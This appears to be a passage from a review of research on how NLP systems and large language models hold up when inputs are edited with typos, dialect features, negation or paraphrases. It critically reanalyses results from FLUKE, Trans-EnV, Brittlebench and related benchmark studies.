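| Invariance | Names | Changing "Chicago" to "Dallas" in a message to an airline should not change its sentiment | 20.8 |
| Directional expectation | Vocabulary | Adding "You are lame" should not make a complaint more positive | 34.6 |

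A minimum functionality test consists of new, simple items with known labels. For example, the tester writes a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and a program fills the slots from word lists. An invariance test changes the text in a way that should preserve the label. A directional expectation test only requires the system's score to move in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Invariance and directional expectation tests don't need recorded labels, so testers can run them on any text, including real customer messages.

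Ribeiro and colleagues tested systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and all three failed nearly every item in which neutral words separated a negation from the positive word it applied to. These rates don't measure how often the systems fail in normal use, because the templates all target one difficulty. Hundreds of sentences from one template are also much weaker evidence than hundreds of unrelated sentences.

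In the user study, 18 people with experience in NLP spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those using CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as the others and found almost three times as many bugs. Another team, responsible for a commercial sentiment system, found new bugs in the system even after testing it extensively. The grid evidently helps people think of tests, but they still have to write them. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, note that inventing items from scratch takes time and creativity, and that the items may cover little of the language people use.

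### Toolkits and the quality of their edits

Several groups therefore published collections of ready-made edits for existing datasets. *TextFlint* (2021) combined general edits, task-specific edits and adversarial attacks in one package. Dhole, Gangal and colleagues released NL-Augmenter the same year, with 117 transformations from many contributors and 23 filters for selecting particular kinds of item.

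Moradi and Samwald wrote 14 kinds of edit, seven to characters and seven to words, and applied them to five tasks. A character edit might turn "first" into "firsdt" or "octopus" into "OCTOPUS". A word edit might repeat a word, change the tense or insert "not". RoBERTa's score for sorting questions by type fell from 93.1 to 79.2 when one word contained an extra letter, but only to 89.4 when the tense changed.

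They then asked 20 people to compare edited texts with the originals. The answers differed sharply between two groups of edits:

| Edits | Still valid (%) | Meaningful, but needs a new label (%) | No longer meaningful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits, repeated words, verb number, tense | 94 | – | – |
| Deleted words, synonyms, negation, word order | 39 | 12 | 49 |

The 94% may be too high, since participants could see the original text and didn't have to understand the edited version on its own. The 39% matters more, because a toolkit that applies the second group of edits unchecked will produce mostly faulty items.

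Moradi and Samwald knew this and checked the deletions, synonyms and negations by hand. Checking took about a minute per item, so they stopped once they had 200 usable items per dataset. They did not check the changes of word order, although these were in the unreliable group in their user study. One such change turned "What is the most common eye color?" into "What is the common most color eye?", which is still clear enough, but other reordered items may not be. RoBERTa's fall from 93.1 to 78.5 on reordered questions is therefore harder to interpret than its results for tense or repeated words.

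With a rule, no one has to write each edit by hand, but someone often still has to check it. At a minute each, checking 10,000 items would take about 167 hours.

### One name for different edits

According to *perturber* (Tran, 2026), toolkits have not given researchers a shared set of edits that would make their studies comparable. Existing tools tie their edits to a particular testing system, so each research group programs its own versions, and "typos" in one study may not mean the same thing as "typos" in another.

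Tran argues this without measuring how much the differences affect scores, but three synonym tests illustrate the point. Abdou and colleagues replaced only the two parties in each puzzle with synonyms. Moradi and Samwald replaced words anywhere in the text with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of word relations, and people then removed the bad results. Tran's own edit also uses WordNet, but selects a synonym that fits the word's sense in context. A five-point drop would therefore not mean the same thing on each test.

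Tran's remedy is perturber, a free program from IBM with 68 defined edits in 11 families. A researcher chooses an edit and a random seed, and the same choices give exactly the same output each time, except for edits that rely on a language model. The program can also run ten edits from Brittlebench, a separate robustness study, so that researchers can reproduce them.

Fixing the definition of an edit doesn't show that the edit is valid. Tran had an LLM judge whether edits to six texts preserved their meaning. Edits to layout and padding always passed, while edits to words passed 74% of the time. The judge made at least one doubtful decision, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which seems unlikely to have the same answer. Tran accordingly describes the scores as a demonstration that the checking works, not as a validated rating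 of each edit.

### Dialects as lists of features

Rewriting text in a dialect requires much more linguistic knowledge than adding typos or substituting synonyms, because a dialect differs from standard English in many ways at once. Linguists have catalogued these differences. The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, compiled by 84 linguists, records how common each of 235 grammatical features is in 77 varieties. One feature is the use of "myself" instead of "I" in phrases like "my brother and myself".

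In *Multi-VALUE* (2022), Ziems, Held and colleagues turned 189 such features into program rules and combined them to imitate 50 English dialects. Each rule uses a sentence's grammar to find a place where the feature could occur, then makes the change. They also worked with native speakers of Chicano and Indian English to produce checked versions of one question-answering dataset.

In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) objected that such rules take a lot of work to write and miss differences in word choice and in how people use language in context. They kept the catalogue of features but replaced the coded rules with written guidelines for an LLM. Each guideline has a test for whether the feature can apply and instructions for applying it. For "myself", the LLM checks whether "I" is one of two subjects joined by "and" or "or". If so, it replaces "I" with "myself".

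GPT-4 wrote the guidelines, a smaller model applied them one at a time, and a third model compared the sentence with the original after every change and rejected changes that altered the meaning. One question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changed as follows:

| Feature applied | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None | There are 66 fish in the fish tank. |
| Regular plural "-s" on irregular nouns | There are 66 fishs in the fish tank. |
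| "There's" with a plural | There's 66 fishs in the fish tank. |

Lee and colleagues converted six benchmarks into 38 varieties of English. Eighteen are regional dialects, including Irish, Appalachian and Newfoundland English. The other 20 imitate the English of learners with ten first languages at two levels of proficiency. FLUKE's dialect test covers only Singaporean creole English.

No atlas lists the errors that learners with each first language make, so the researchers ran a grammar checker over learners' essays and kept the errors that were significantly more common for one language. For Japanese speakers, these include leaving out articles. The researchers also replaced advanced vocabulary with simpler words and dropped items that they couldn't simplify enough, which left only 51.6% of MMLU at the lower level.

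A specialist in second-language acquisition advised throughout and reviewed every guideline. Native speakers of French and Spanish checked the features for learners with those first languages. Three annotators with academic-level English then judged 150 converted sentences from six LLMs and accepted 88%. They accepted 23 of the 25 sentences from the model that did the actual conversion. The annotators knew the features, but Lee and colleagues don't describe them as speakers of the dialects, who would be better placed to notice odd forms such as "fishs".

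### How far scores fell

The seven LLMs that Lee and colleagues tested usually did worse on the converted benchmarks, with reported drops of up to 12.5% for dialects and 46.3% for learner English. These figures closely match the average losses, in percentage points, across many converted versions of WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles. Losses on some individual versions were larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 68.3% on the Newfoundland version, and Qwen 2.5 fell from 83.7% to 31.6% on one of the learner versions.

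That last score must reflect more than robustness. Guessing between WinoGrande's two options would score about 50%, yet all seven models averaged less than that on the learner versions. The instructions allowed them to answer "none of the above", and they probably often did. That answer may have been correct, for instance if the conversion had simplified a noun in the sentence so that it no longer matched either option.

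The rules also appear to have damaged some maths problems. In the opening of one, rules for singular nouns and missing prepositions turned "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" into "Joe has twice many car Robert". A reader can guess what this means, but the wording no longer expresses the comparison on which the sum depends. The model that checked meanings was instructed to ignore grammar and missing prepositions. Human review of its decisions found a precision of 83.6%, which implies that about one in six of the sentences it accepted had lost or changed their meaning.

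Faults at that rate could explain much of the drop in scores. On the lower-level learner versions of GSM8K, the seven models averaged between 71.9% and 76.7%, about 16 to 21 points below their original scores. Lee and colleagues report no scores for people on the converted items, so we cannot tell how much of the drop comes from the difficulty of learner English and how much from faulty conversion.

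The comparison between varieties has a similar problem. The models did relatively well on English as written by French and Italian speakers and badly on English as written by Arabic and Turkish speakers. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to how much text in each language the models saw in training. But the conversion made only about one change per item for French and Italian, and nearly three for Arabic and Turkish. Scores also barely fell for the dialect of south-east England, where the conversion changed only 17% of MMLU items, compared with 95% for Newfoundland English. A variety with more changes may be harder simply because the conversion had more chances to introduce errors.

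Some of the changes in score are unrelated to dialect. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79.4% on the original HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and 86.8% on the south-east England version, in which 77% of the items were unchanged. The edits alone could explain that gain only if the model went from wrong to right on about a third of the edited items, but it had got only about a fifth of the whole benchmark wrong. Variation between runs or a fault in reading the model's answers is a more likely cause.

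Despite these problems, it is reasonable to conclude that regional grammar makes questions slightly harder for LLMs. Most dialect versions of the knowledge benchmarks lowered the models' scores by a point or two, and the losses occurred across most models and varieties. People need to check the much larger figures for learner English before anyone relies on them.

### What rules cannot do

A catalogue of features lists what speakers of a variety can say and roughly how common each feature is, but not when speakers use it. Trans-EnV applies a feature wherever its guideline allows. The average reaches 7.6 features per item in the Newfoundland English version of WinoGrande, where an item is only a sentence or two long. Speakers vary their language with topic and audience, and many write something close to standard English when they type a maths question. A learner who leaves out articles more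 often than other learners still uses some. Converted text can therefore be unlike anything a real person would write, even when every feature in it is genuine.

The same doubt applies to added sentences and typos. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested changes that people really make by replacing passages in SQuAD with later versions of the same Wikipedia paragraphs. They kept only questions whose recorded answer still appeared in the new text. Sixteen fine-tuned encoders lost at most 1% of their score on the original SQuAD, and at most about 3% on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. These losses are much smaller than the 23 points BERT lost on AddSent.

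The two results are compatible. AddSent builds its sentence from the question, so every edit targets the information the system needs, while a Wikipedia editor has no question in mind. Wu and colleagues compared items on which at least one system went from right to wrong with items on which every system stayed right. Among answerable questions, the editors had left the sentence containing the answer unchanged in 34.5% of the first group and 71.5% of the second. The type of edit made no clear difference, and even vandalism sometimes helped a system reach the right answer. A rule that alters words at random will also often miss the text that matters, so a small average drop may only mean that most of the edits changed text the system didn't need.

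## FLUKE: edits written by a language model and checked by people

A rule-based program can make only the changes that someone has specified in detail, and editing by hand is slow. In FLUKE, which Otmakhova and colleagues first posted in April 2025 and published in revised form in March 2026, an LLM writes each edit from a short instruction, and people decide whether to keep it. The researchers made 17 kinds of edit to six datasets and tested eight models on the edited data.

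### From instruction to checked item

The LLM, GPT-4o, gets a separate prompt template for each kind of edit. The template for compound words is an instruction to replace a word that has a single root with one that has several. In "Joe raced against Steven because he thought it would be easy", "easy" became "a no-brainer". A filter then discards edits with a large edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

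Four crowd workers judged whether each remaining edit followed the instruction, made sense and was fluent. Workers from Singapore judged the Singaporean English. The researchers mixed in four edits that didn't match the instruction and dropped workers who accepted more than one of them, which left at least two judgements per edit. They kept an edit if a majority approved it.

The researchers report the share of edits that people kept for 14 of the 17 tests. For ten of these, people kept 72% to 93%. The lowest share was 50%, for replacing a word that has a prefix or suffix with one that has neither. In "a somewhat tedious film", for example, "dull" is a correct replacement for "tedious", but "boring" is not, because it also has a suffix.

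For the classification tasks, workers then labelled edited items without seeing the original label. Negation changed the correct answer for 41% to 53% of items, depending on the task, and swapping grammatical roles changed it for 82% of the pronoun puzzles. The crowd work cost €7,233 in total.

The researchers used a simpler check for school maths problems and writing instructions, keeping, relabelling or rejecting each edit. They rejected an edit that changed "3 blue birds" to "3 sprat birds" because a reader couldn't tell whether sprat birds count as blue.

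This process left about 100 items for most combinations of test and task.

### The 17 tests on six tasks

The tests cover seven levels of language. Six range from spelling to dialect. The other, which Otmakhova and colleagues call bias, uses dated words ("commence" for "start"), names and places from under-represented regions, and changes in length.

Three of the eight models, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, are small and fine-tuned for each classification task. The other five are LLMs: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest Llama 3.1, and two that reason before answering, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. FLUKE tests only the LLMs on the two tasks that require written answers, GSM8K (school maths) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as using a word at least three times).

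The table shows the unrobustness score U, the percentage of items on which a model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, averaged over the models. The last column is the unweighted average of the task figures.

| Level | Test | Sentiment | Dialogue contradiction | Pronouns | Named entities | GSM8K | IFEval | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Dated words | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
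| Bias | Geography | 6.0 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| Bias | Length | 3.0 | 5.6 | 15.3 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| Orthography | Spelling | 2.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Orthography | Capital letters | 2.5 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| Orthography | Punctuation | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| Morphology | Prefixes and suffixes | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | – | – | 3.7 |
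| Morphology | Compound words | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.3 | – | – | 4.5 |
| Syntax | Voice | 6.8 | 6.6 | 26.2 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Syntax | Grammatical role | 5.7 | 13.7 | 21.9 | 9.3 | – | – | 12.7 |
| Syntax | Conjunction | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Semantics | Word choice | 4.1 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Semantics | Negation | 19.1 | 30.0 | 24.4 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 | 19.5 |
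| Discourse | Discourse markers | 4.3 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 4.2 | – | – | 5.8 |
| Discourse | Appraisal | 14.1 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Varieties | Casual style | 5.5 | 7.2 | 15.8 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| Varieties | Dialect | 6.5 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 9.6 |

In the pronoun puzzles, switching between active and passive voice produced the highest average U, 26%, with scores ranging from 9.5% for GPT-5 to 41.1% for T5. Some of the changes in the models' answers may be legitimate, because a passive can alter which party a pronoun naturally refers to. The published relabelling figures cover only eight combinations of test and task, none of which involves voice. When Abdou and colleagues put Winograd schemas into the passive, people changed about 9% of their answers. That was a different dataset, but it suggests that GPT-5's score may be close to what people would get.

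Finding named entities means marking every person, place, organisation and so on in a text. On this task, the geography test caused by far the most change, at 26%. Negation, which did a lot of harm on other tasks, averaged only 7%, because a person's name is still a name in a negated sentence.

On GSM8K, negation averaged 13% and every other test between 0.6% and 4%. In one problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on varsity. The answer is the number of students not on varsity, 24 − 7 = 17. In the edited version, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on varsity, so the answer becomes 7. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret the models' failures on such items as a sign of memorisation. That is plausible for a dataset as widely copied as GSM8K, but a model might also treat the edited sentence as an error and solve the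 more natural problem. Comparing results on familiar and newly written problems would help distinguish these explanations.

Instruction following was sensitive to almost every kind of edit. Negation averaged 23% and every test averaged at least 5.8%, even though many of the edits changed only a word or a capital letter.

The high figures for negation need some caution on every task where negation changes the label. A model fails those items by keeping its old answer, so the failure is more one of comprehension than of instability. The people who relabelled the items also agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.39 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some of the new labels are probably debatable.

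### How well the main findings hold up

The first finding, that the most damaging axis depends on the task, has strong support. GPT-4o's U for voice is 26% on pronouns and 2% on GSM8K, and the 95% confidence intervals (18.5% to 36.0% and 0.6% to 7.0%) are far apart. Testing only one task would give a misleading list of which edits matter. For example, changing capital letters hardly affects sentiment but matters for finding names.

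Otmakhova and colleagues also conclude that fluent, natural edits do more harm on average than corruptions such as typos, but the averages they publish for this comparison leave out several tasks. Their figures for spelling, capital letters and punctuation cover only sentiment, dialogue and GSM8K, which excludes the three tasks where changing capital letters did the most harm. Over all six tasks, the average for capital letters is 6.0% instead of the published 2.7%, and the average for dialect is 9.6% instead of 13.3%.

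With the missing tasks restored, the conclusion still holds for voice, style, dialect and negation, but not for all fluent edits. Changing capital letters does as much harm as changing word choice, and more than edits involving compound words or dated words. The comparison also doesn't separate the type of edit from its size, since a spelling edit can change a single letter while a change of style or dialect may affect most of a sentence.

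Reasoning models were steadier on some tasks and less steady on others. On pronouns, GPT-5's U averaged 7.7%, compared with 9.7% to 12.7% for the three LLMs that answer directly. On named entities, U averaged 9.3% for GPT-5 and 13.0% for DeepSeek R1, compared with 6.4% to 7.5% for the direct-answer models. But the researchers ran the direct-answer models at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling, and the reasoning models at their default temperature of 1. DeepSeek R1's U on named entities was at least 8% on every test, however trivial the edit, which suggests that a good part of it came from random variation.

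Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit a text had did not consistently help. Its average U changed by only 0.2 points, although three of the tests on IFEval got worse by 6 points each.

The last finding is that scale helps mainly with surface changes. It rests on three sizes of Llama 3.1 tested on GSM8K:

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
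| Voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Word choice | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 13 tests | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Larger models handled spelling edits better, but they also improved on voice, word choice and style, which are hardly surface features in the same sense. Negation, which often changes the right answer, remained by far the hardest test for the two larger models. The larger models were generally better at keeping an answer that should stay the same, but improved little, if at all, at noticing when it should change.

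### What 100 items can show

With 100 items, one changed answer moves U by one point, which is precise enough to detect large effects. For voice edits on pronouns, Llama 3.1's U of 30.5% has an interval of 22.2% to 40.4%, well above GPT-5's 5.1% to 17.0%. But Claude 3.5's U of 15.8% has an interval of 9.8% to 24.4%, which overlaps with GPT-5's, so the order of those two is uncertain.

On GSM8K, the scores are mostly too imprecise to rank the milder tests. A typical pair of scores is 1% and 4%, with overlapping intervals of 0.2% to 5.4% and 1.6% to 9.8%. Averaging over five models helps less than it might seem to, because all five answered the same items, so one awkward problem can affect them all.

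GPT-5 changed none of its answers when GSM8K problems contained dated words, and the researchers give an interval of 0% to 0%, which a sample of 100 cannot justify. The method that reproduces their other intervals for this task would put the upper limit at about 3.7%.

FLUKE has more than 670 combinations of model, test and task, so a few will look unusual by chance. A surprising score in one combination is a reason to test more items. Patterns that recur across models, such as the trouble with negation, are much more reliable. There may also be clerical errors. On named entities, the three small models have exactly the same scores and intervals on the length test as on the style test, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

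### When the writer of the edits takes the test

GPT-4o wrote the edits and was also one of the models tested, and its own wording may be easier for it to process than for other models. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) uses the term "test-set generation self-bias" for the inflated score a model gets on a test set it generated.

Otmakhova and colleagues answer by comparing, for each test, how often people accepted GPT-4o's edits with how robust GPT-4o was to them. They found no significant correlation. Dialect often disrupted GPT-4o's performance even though it wrote dialect well, and it handled compound words easily despite writing them badly.

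This shows that a model can write a feature well and still handle it badly. It doesn't settle the objection, because GPT-4o could do badly on dialect and still have an advantage over other models on dialect that it wrote itself. The main results are better evidence. Of the three LLMs that answer directly, GPT-4o was the steadiest only on sentiment, and it was the least steady on pronouns, named entities and dialogue. Any advantage was therefore too small to put it ahead, although the proper test would be to have another model write a second set of edits.

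There is also a good reason to expect a small advantage. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven LLMs write their own benchmarks in maths and language understanding, and measured how well each did relative to the others on its own benchmark and on one made by people. Models did relatively better on their own. The researchers then separated three causes:

| Cause | Share of the bias in maths (%) | Share in language understanding (%) |
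|---|---|---|
| The model's wrong labels match its own wrong answers | 67 | 80 |
| The model chooses topics it is good at | 18 | 11 |
| The model finds its own style easier | 15 | 9 |

FLUKE takes its questions from existing datasets and makes people responsible for the labels, which should remove most of the first two causes. The third cause is style, and a small edit keeps most of the original style.

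Having people make the final check also avoids the problem Tang and Qu found, where LLM checkers flagged valid items that were hard for models. But people can only choose among the edits GPT-4o produced. In a test such as prefixes and suffixes, where half the attempts failed, the edits that passed may be the simpler cases.

### Gains and random changes counted as failures

Otmakhova and colleagues count improvements against a model because they show that it depended on the wording. Their largest result for named entities, a U of 26% in the geography test, shows that performance varies with the region a name comes from. It does not show that unfamiliar names made the models fail, since the models often identified the new, "exotic" names more easily than the originals. Reporting gains and losses separately would make this clear.

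Random variation is a harder problem, and temperature 0 only partly solves it. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, explains that the order in which a processor adds numbers depends on how many requests it is handling, and that the resulting rounding differences can reverse the choice between two closely matched words. In a long chain of reasoning, one such reversal can change everything after it. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 programming tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature 0. Programming takes many steps, so short classification answers probably vary less.

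Some studies find that this variation is small. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) found that accuracy varied little over three runs at temperature 0.7 compared with the drop caused by human rewording. The result is less reassuring for U, because random gains and losses cancel out in accuracy but not in U.

The remedy is to compare every targeted edit with a baseline, a neutral paraphrase that changes about as many words, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Compared to What?*. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable figure, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. They also measure how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

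Otmakhova and colleagues have no such baseline, but their mildest tests can serve as a rough substitute. On IFEval, spelling averages 5.8% and punctuation 8.7%. Negation is far above both at 23%, and there is a reasonable case that the 13% for dialect is also a real effect. Word choice (8.3%), conjunctions (8.6%) and appraisal (7.1%) fall between spelling and punctuation, so there is little reason to think the models had trouble with those features in particular. On GSM8K, the mildest tests are around 1%, so the 13% for negation is clearly a real effect.

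### Newer models

GPT-5, the newest model tested in FLUKE, was released in August 2025. Later studies have used different edits, so they can only partly check FLUKE's conclusions.

Language models still appear robust to rewording in school maths problems. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.1, and ran each at least five times per problem. Paraphrasing GSM8K changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.0 points. Changing the story but keeping the calculation, such as turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour, lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 6.8 points. People validated every rewritten problem, but the selection favoured rewrites that some, but not all, of three other LLMs solved, which probably made the set harder.

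*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models, the strongest of which was o4-mini. The better models handled paraphrases, typos and format changes well. All four did badly on problems with contradictory instructions or an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of objecting.

Instruction following remains more fragile. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to write nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Some variants changed the requirements, for example from "at least 400" words to "around 450 words". GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the originals, but it passed the original and all nine variants for only 78.4% of the prompts. Much of the difference comes from requiring a model to pass all ten versions.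 A model that passed each version independently 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. GPT-5's failures therefore cluster on certain prompts, and its reliability on any single version is better than the 78.4% might suggest.

Negation remains a problem for language models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that models had answered correctly, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 60.3% of the time. Otherwise they repeated the original answer, which would be Madrid in this example. The six open models tested repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

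Questions like this are odd, and a person might also assume that the "not" was a mistake, so the rates are a poor guide to how often these models misread negation in ordinary text. But the rates fit the results for the three sizes of Llama, where negation remained by far the most damaging test for the two larger models.

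## Whole benchmarks reworded by machine

FLUKE relied on people to check its edits, which kept most of its tests to about 100 items. Two other studies from 2026 used programs and LLMs to reword entire benchmarks. Both studies include MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge with about 14,000 questions.

Their results appear to conflict. Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points on average but left the ranking of 23 LLMs almost unchanged. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that paraphrases did little harm to most models, but a single edit changed the ranking of six models in 63% of cases.

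### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues reworded MMLU, 1,000 questions from SQuAD, and a clinical test called AMEGA. AMEGA has 135 open-ended questions about 20 patient cases. An LLM scores the answers against a list of criteria, with up to 50 points per case.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, rewrote the text. For the synonym edits, the model was instructed to replace words with suitable synonyms, keep specialist terms and list every changed word. For SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged so that the recorded answer would still appear there.

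For the syntactic edits, a parser analysed each sentence, and rules determined which of eight changes the sentence's grammar allowed. For example, a sentence can be made passive only if it has a subject and a direct object and its main verb is not "have". Another change turns "She gave him the book" into "She gave the book to him". Llama then carried out one of the permitted changes.

| Benchmark | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, syntax | Kendall's τ, synonyms | Kendall's τ, syntax |
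|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Kendall's τ compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/(all pairs)

The 23 models form 253 pairs. Synonym substitution reversed the order of only two pairs in the published MMLU scores, with GPT-4.1-mini overtaking GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 3 4B overtaking Llama 3.2 3B. That gives a τ of (251 − 2)/253, or 0.98. A τ of 0.87 means about 16 pairs changed order.

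The rankings were least stable where the drops were small, because the models' scores were closer together there. MMLU scores range from 13% to 86%, so a loss of about eight points for nearly every model changes the ranking little. On SQuAD, 19 of the 23 models have F1 scores between 85 and 95, so a difference of a point or two can move a model several places. GPT-OSS-120b, for example, rose from 14th to 9th after the syntactic edits.

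Kostić and colleagues conclude that LLMs rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract understanding of grammar. This conclusion follows only if the synonym edits left the questions as clear as before.

### When a theory loses its name

The MMLU item about Abraham Maslow is the example that Kostić and colleagues publish, and the edit changed all four of its options:

| Original option | After synonym substitution |
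|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| Hierarchy of needs (correct) | Ladder of necessities (correct) |

The original answer options are all established terms in the psychology of motivation, and none of the replacements is. The edit keeps the label but changes what the question tests, which was whether a student knows which theory is Maslow's. In the new version, the student has to choose the unfamiliar phrase that best fits the idea that some motivations matter more than others. Someone who had never heard of Maslow might pick the ladder because its rungs have an order, and a psychologist would first have to work out which theory each phrase stood for.

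Terms of art pose a worse problem than ordinary synonyms do. Many synonyms work only in some contexts, as with "doubt" and "suspect", but a model that reads the whole sentence can avoid that mistake. With a term of art, each substitution can be right in context and the result still wrong. "Necessities" means much the same as "needs" even when the subject is Maslow, but "hierarchy of needs" is a name, so it can't be reworded using synonyms.

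The prompt had told Llama to keep specialist terms, but here it did not. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the edits and no estimate of how many are faulty, so we don't know how common such cases are. Some of their results fit the idea that lost terms matter. Synonym edits lowered scores most on MMLU, where they reached the answer options, and less on SQuAD, where the answer was protected. The syntactic edits, which kept the terms, lowered MMLU scores far less. But the benchmarks differ in many other ways, and a model might also have trouble with less common words. Rewording the questions while leaving the options alone would help separate the two explanations, as would asking people with the relevant knowledge to answer a sample of the edited items.

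### Do larger models lose more?

On MMLU, the larger models lost more points when words were replaced with synonyms. The correlation between the drop and model size (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.84, and Kostić and colleagues conclude that greater size can reduce robustness. The correlation was negative on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67).

The simpler explanation for the MMLU result is that a model starting near 25%, the score for guessing, has almost no above-chance score to lose. The table therefore shows what share of its above-chance score each model lost, which is 100% minus R, the retention measure from the word-deletion tests. It covers the three open model families with the widest range of sizes.

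| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Drop with synonyms (points) | Share of above-chance score lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 8.7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.7 | 0.9 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24 |
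| Qwen3 30B | 77.2 | 8.4 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16 |

Measured this way, the Gemma models are about equally robust at every size, and the largest Llama and Qwen models are more robust than the smallest ones for which the calculation makes sense. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, scored 13.3% before any rewording. That is well below what random guessing would score, so the model probably often failed to give an answer in the required form. We therefore can't judge its robustness from its change of 0.3 points.

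Faulty items would produce the same pattern. Suppose the edits make a share x of the questions unanswerable, so every model has to guess on them and gets 25% right. A model with original accuracy a (in %) then drops to (1 − x) × a + x × 25, a loss of x × (a − 25). If x is 17%, a model that starts at 85% loses about 10 points and one that starts at 40% loses about 2.6, close to the figures in the table. This doesn't prove that 17% of the items are faulty, because the losses would be the same if those questions were answerable but the new wording left the models guessing. In either case, the correlation with size would appear even if large and small models were equally robust.

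### The edits in Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues tested 15 kinds of edit on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and also tried some of them on GSM8K (school maths) and HumanEval (writing short programs). The edits fall into four groups:

- Word-level edits add typos or extra spaces, delete function words, and split or merge words.
- Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the text.
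- Added context gives the model a persona, makes an emotional appeal or includes an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or whatever GPT-4o chooses.

The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. For each group of edits, Romanou and colleagues report the drop caused by the most harmful one. The table also gives the average drop across the group, calculated from their detailed results. All figures are averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5 74.0% before the edits.

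| Group | Claude Opus 4.5, worst edit | Claude Opus 4.5, average | GPT-5, worst edit | GPT-5, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Padding | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Added context | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Choosing the worst of several edits makes a model look more fragile than it usually is. On average, padding lowered neither model's score, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 1.5 points from padding with spaces.

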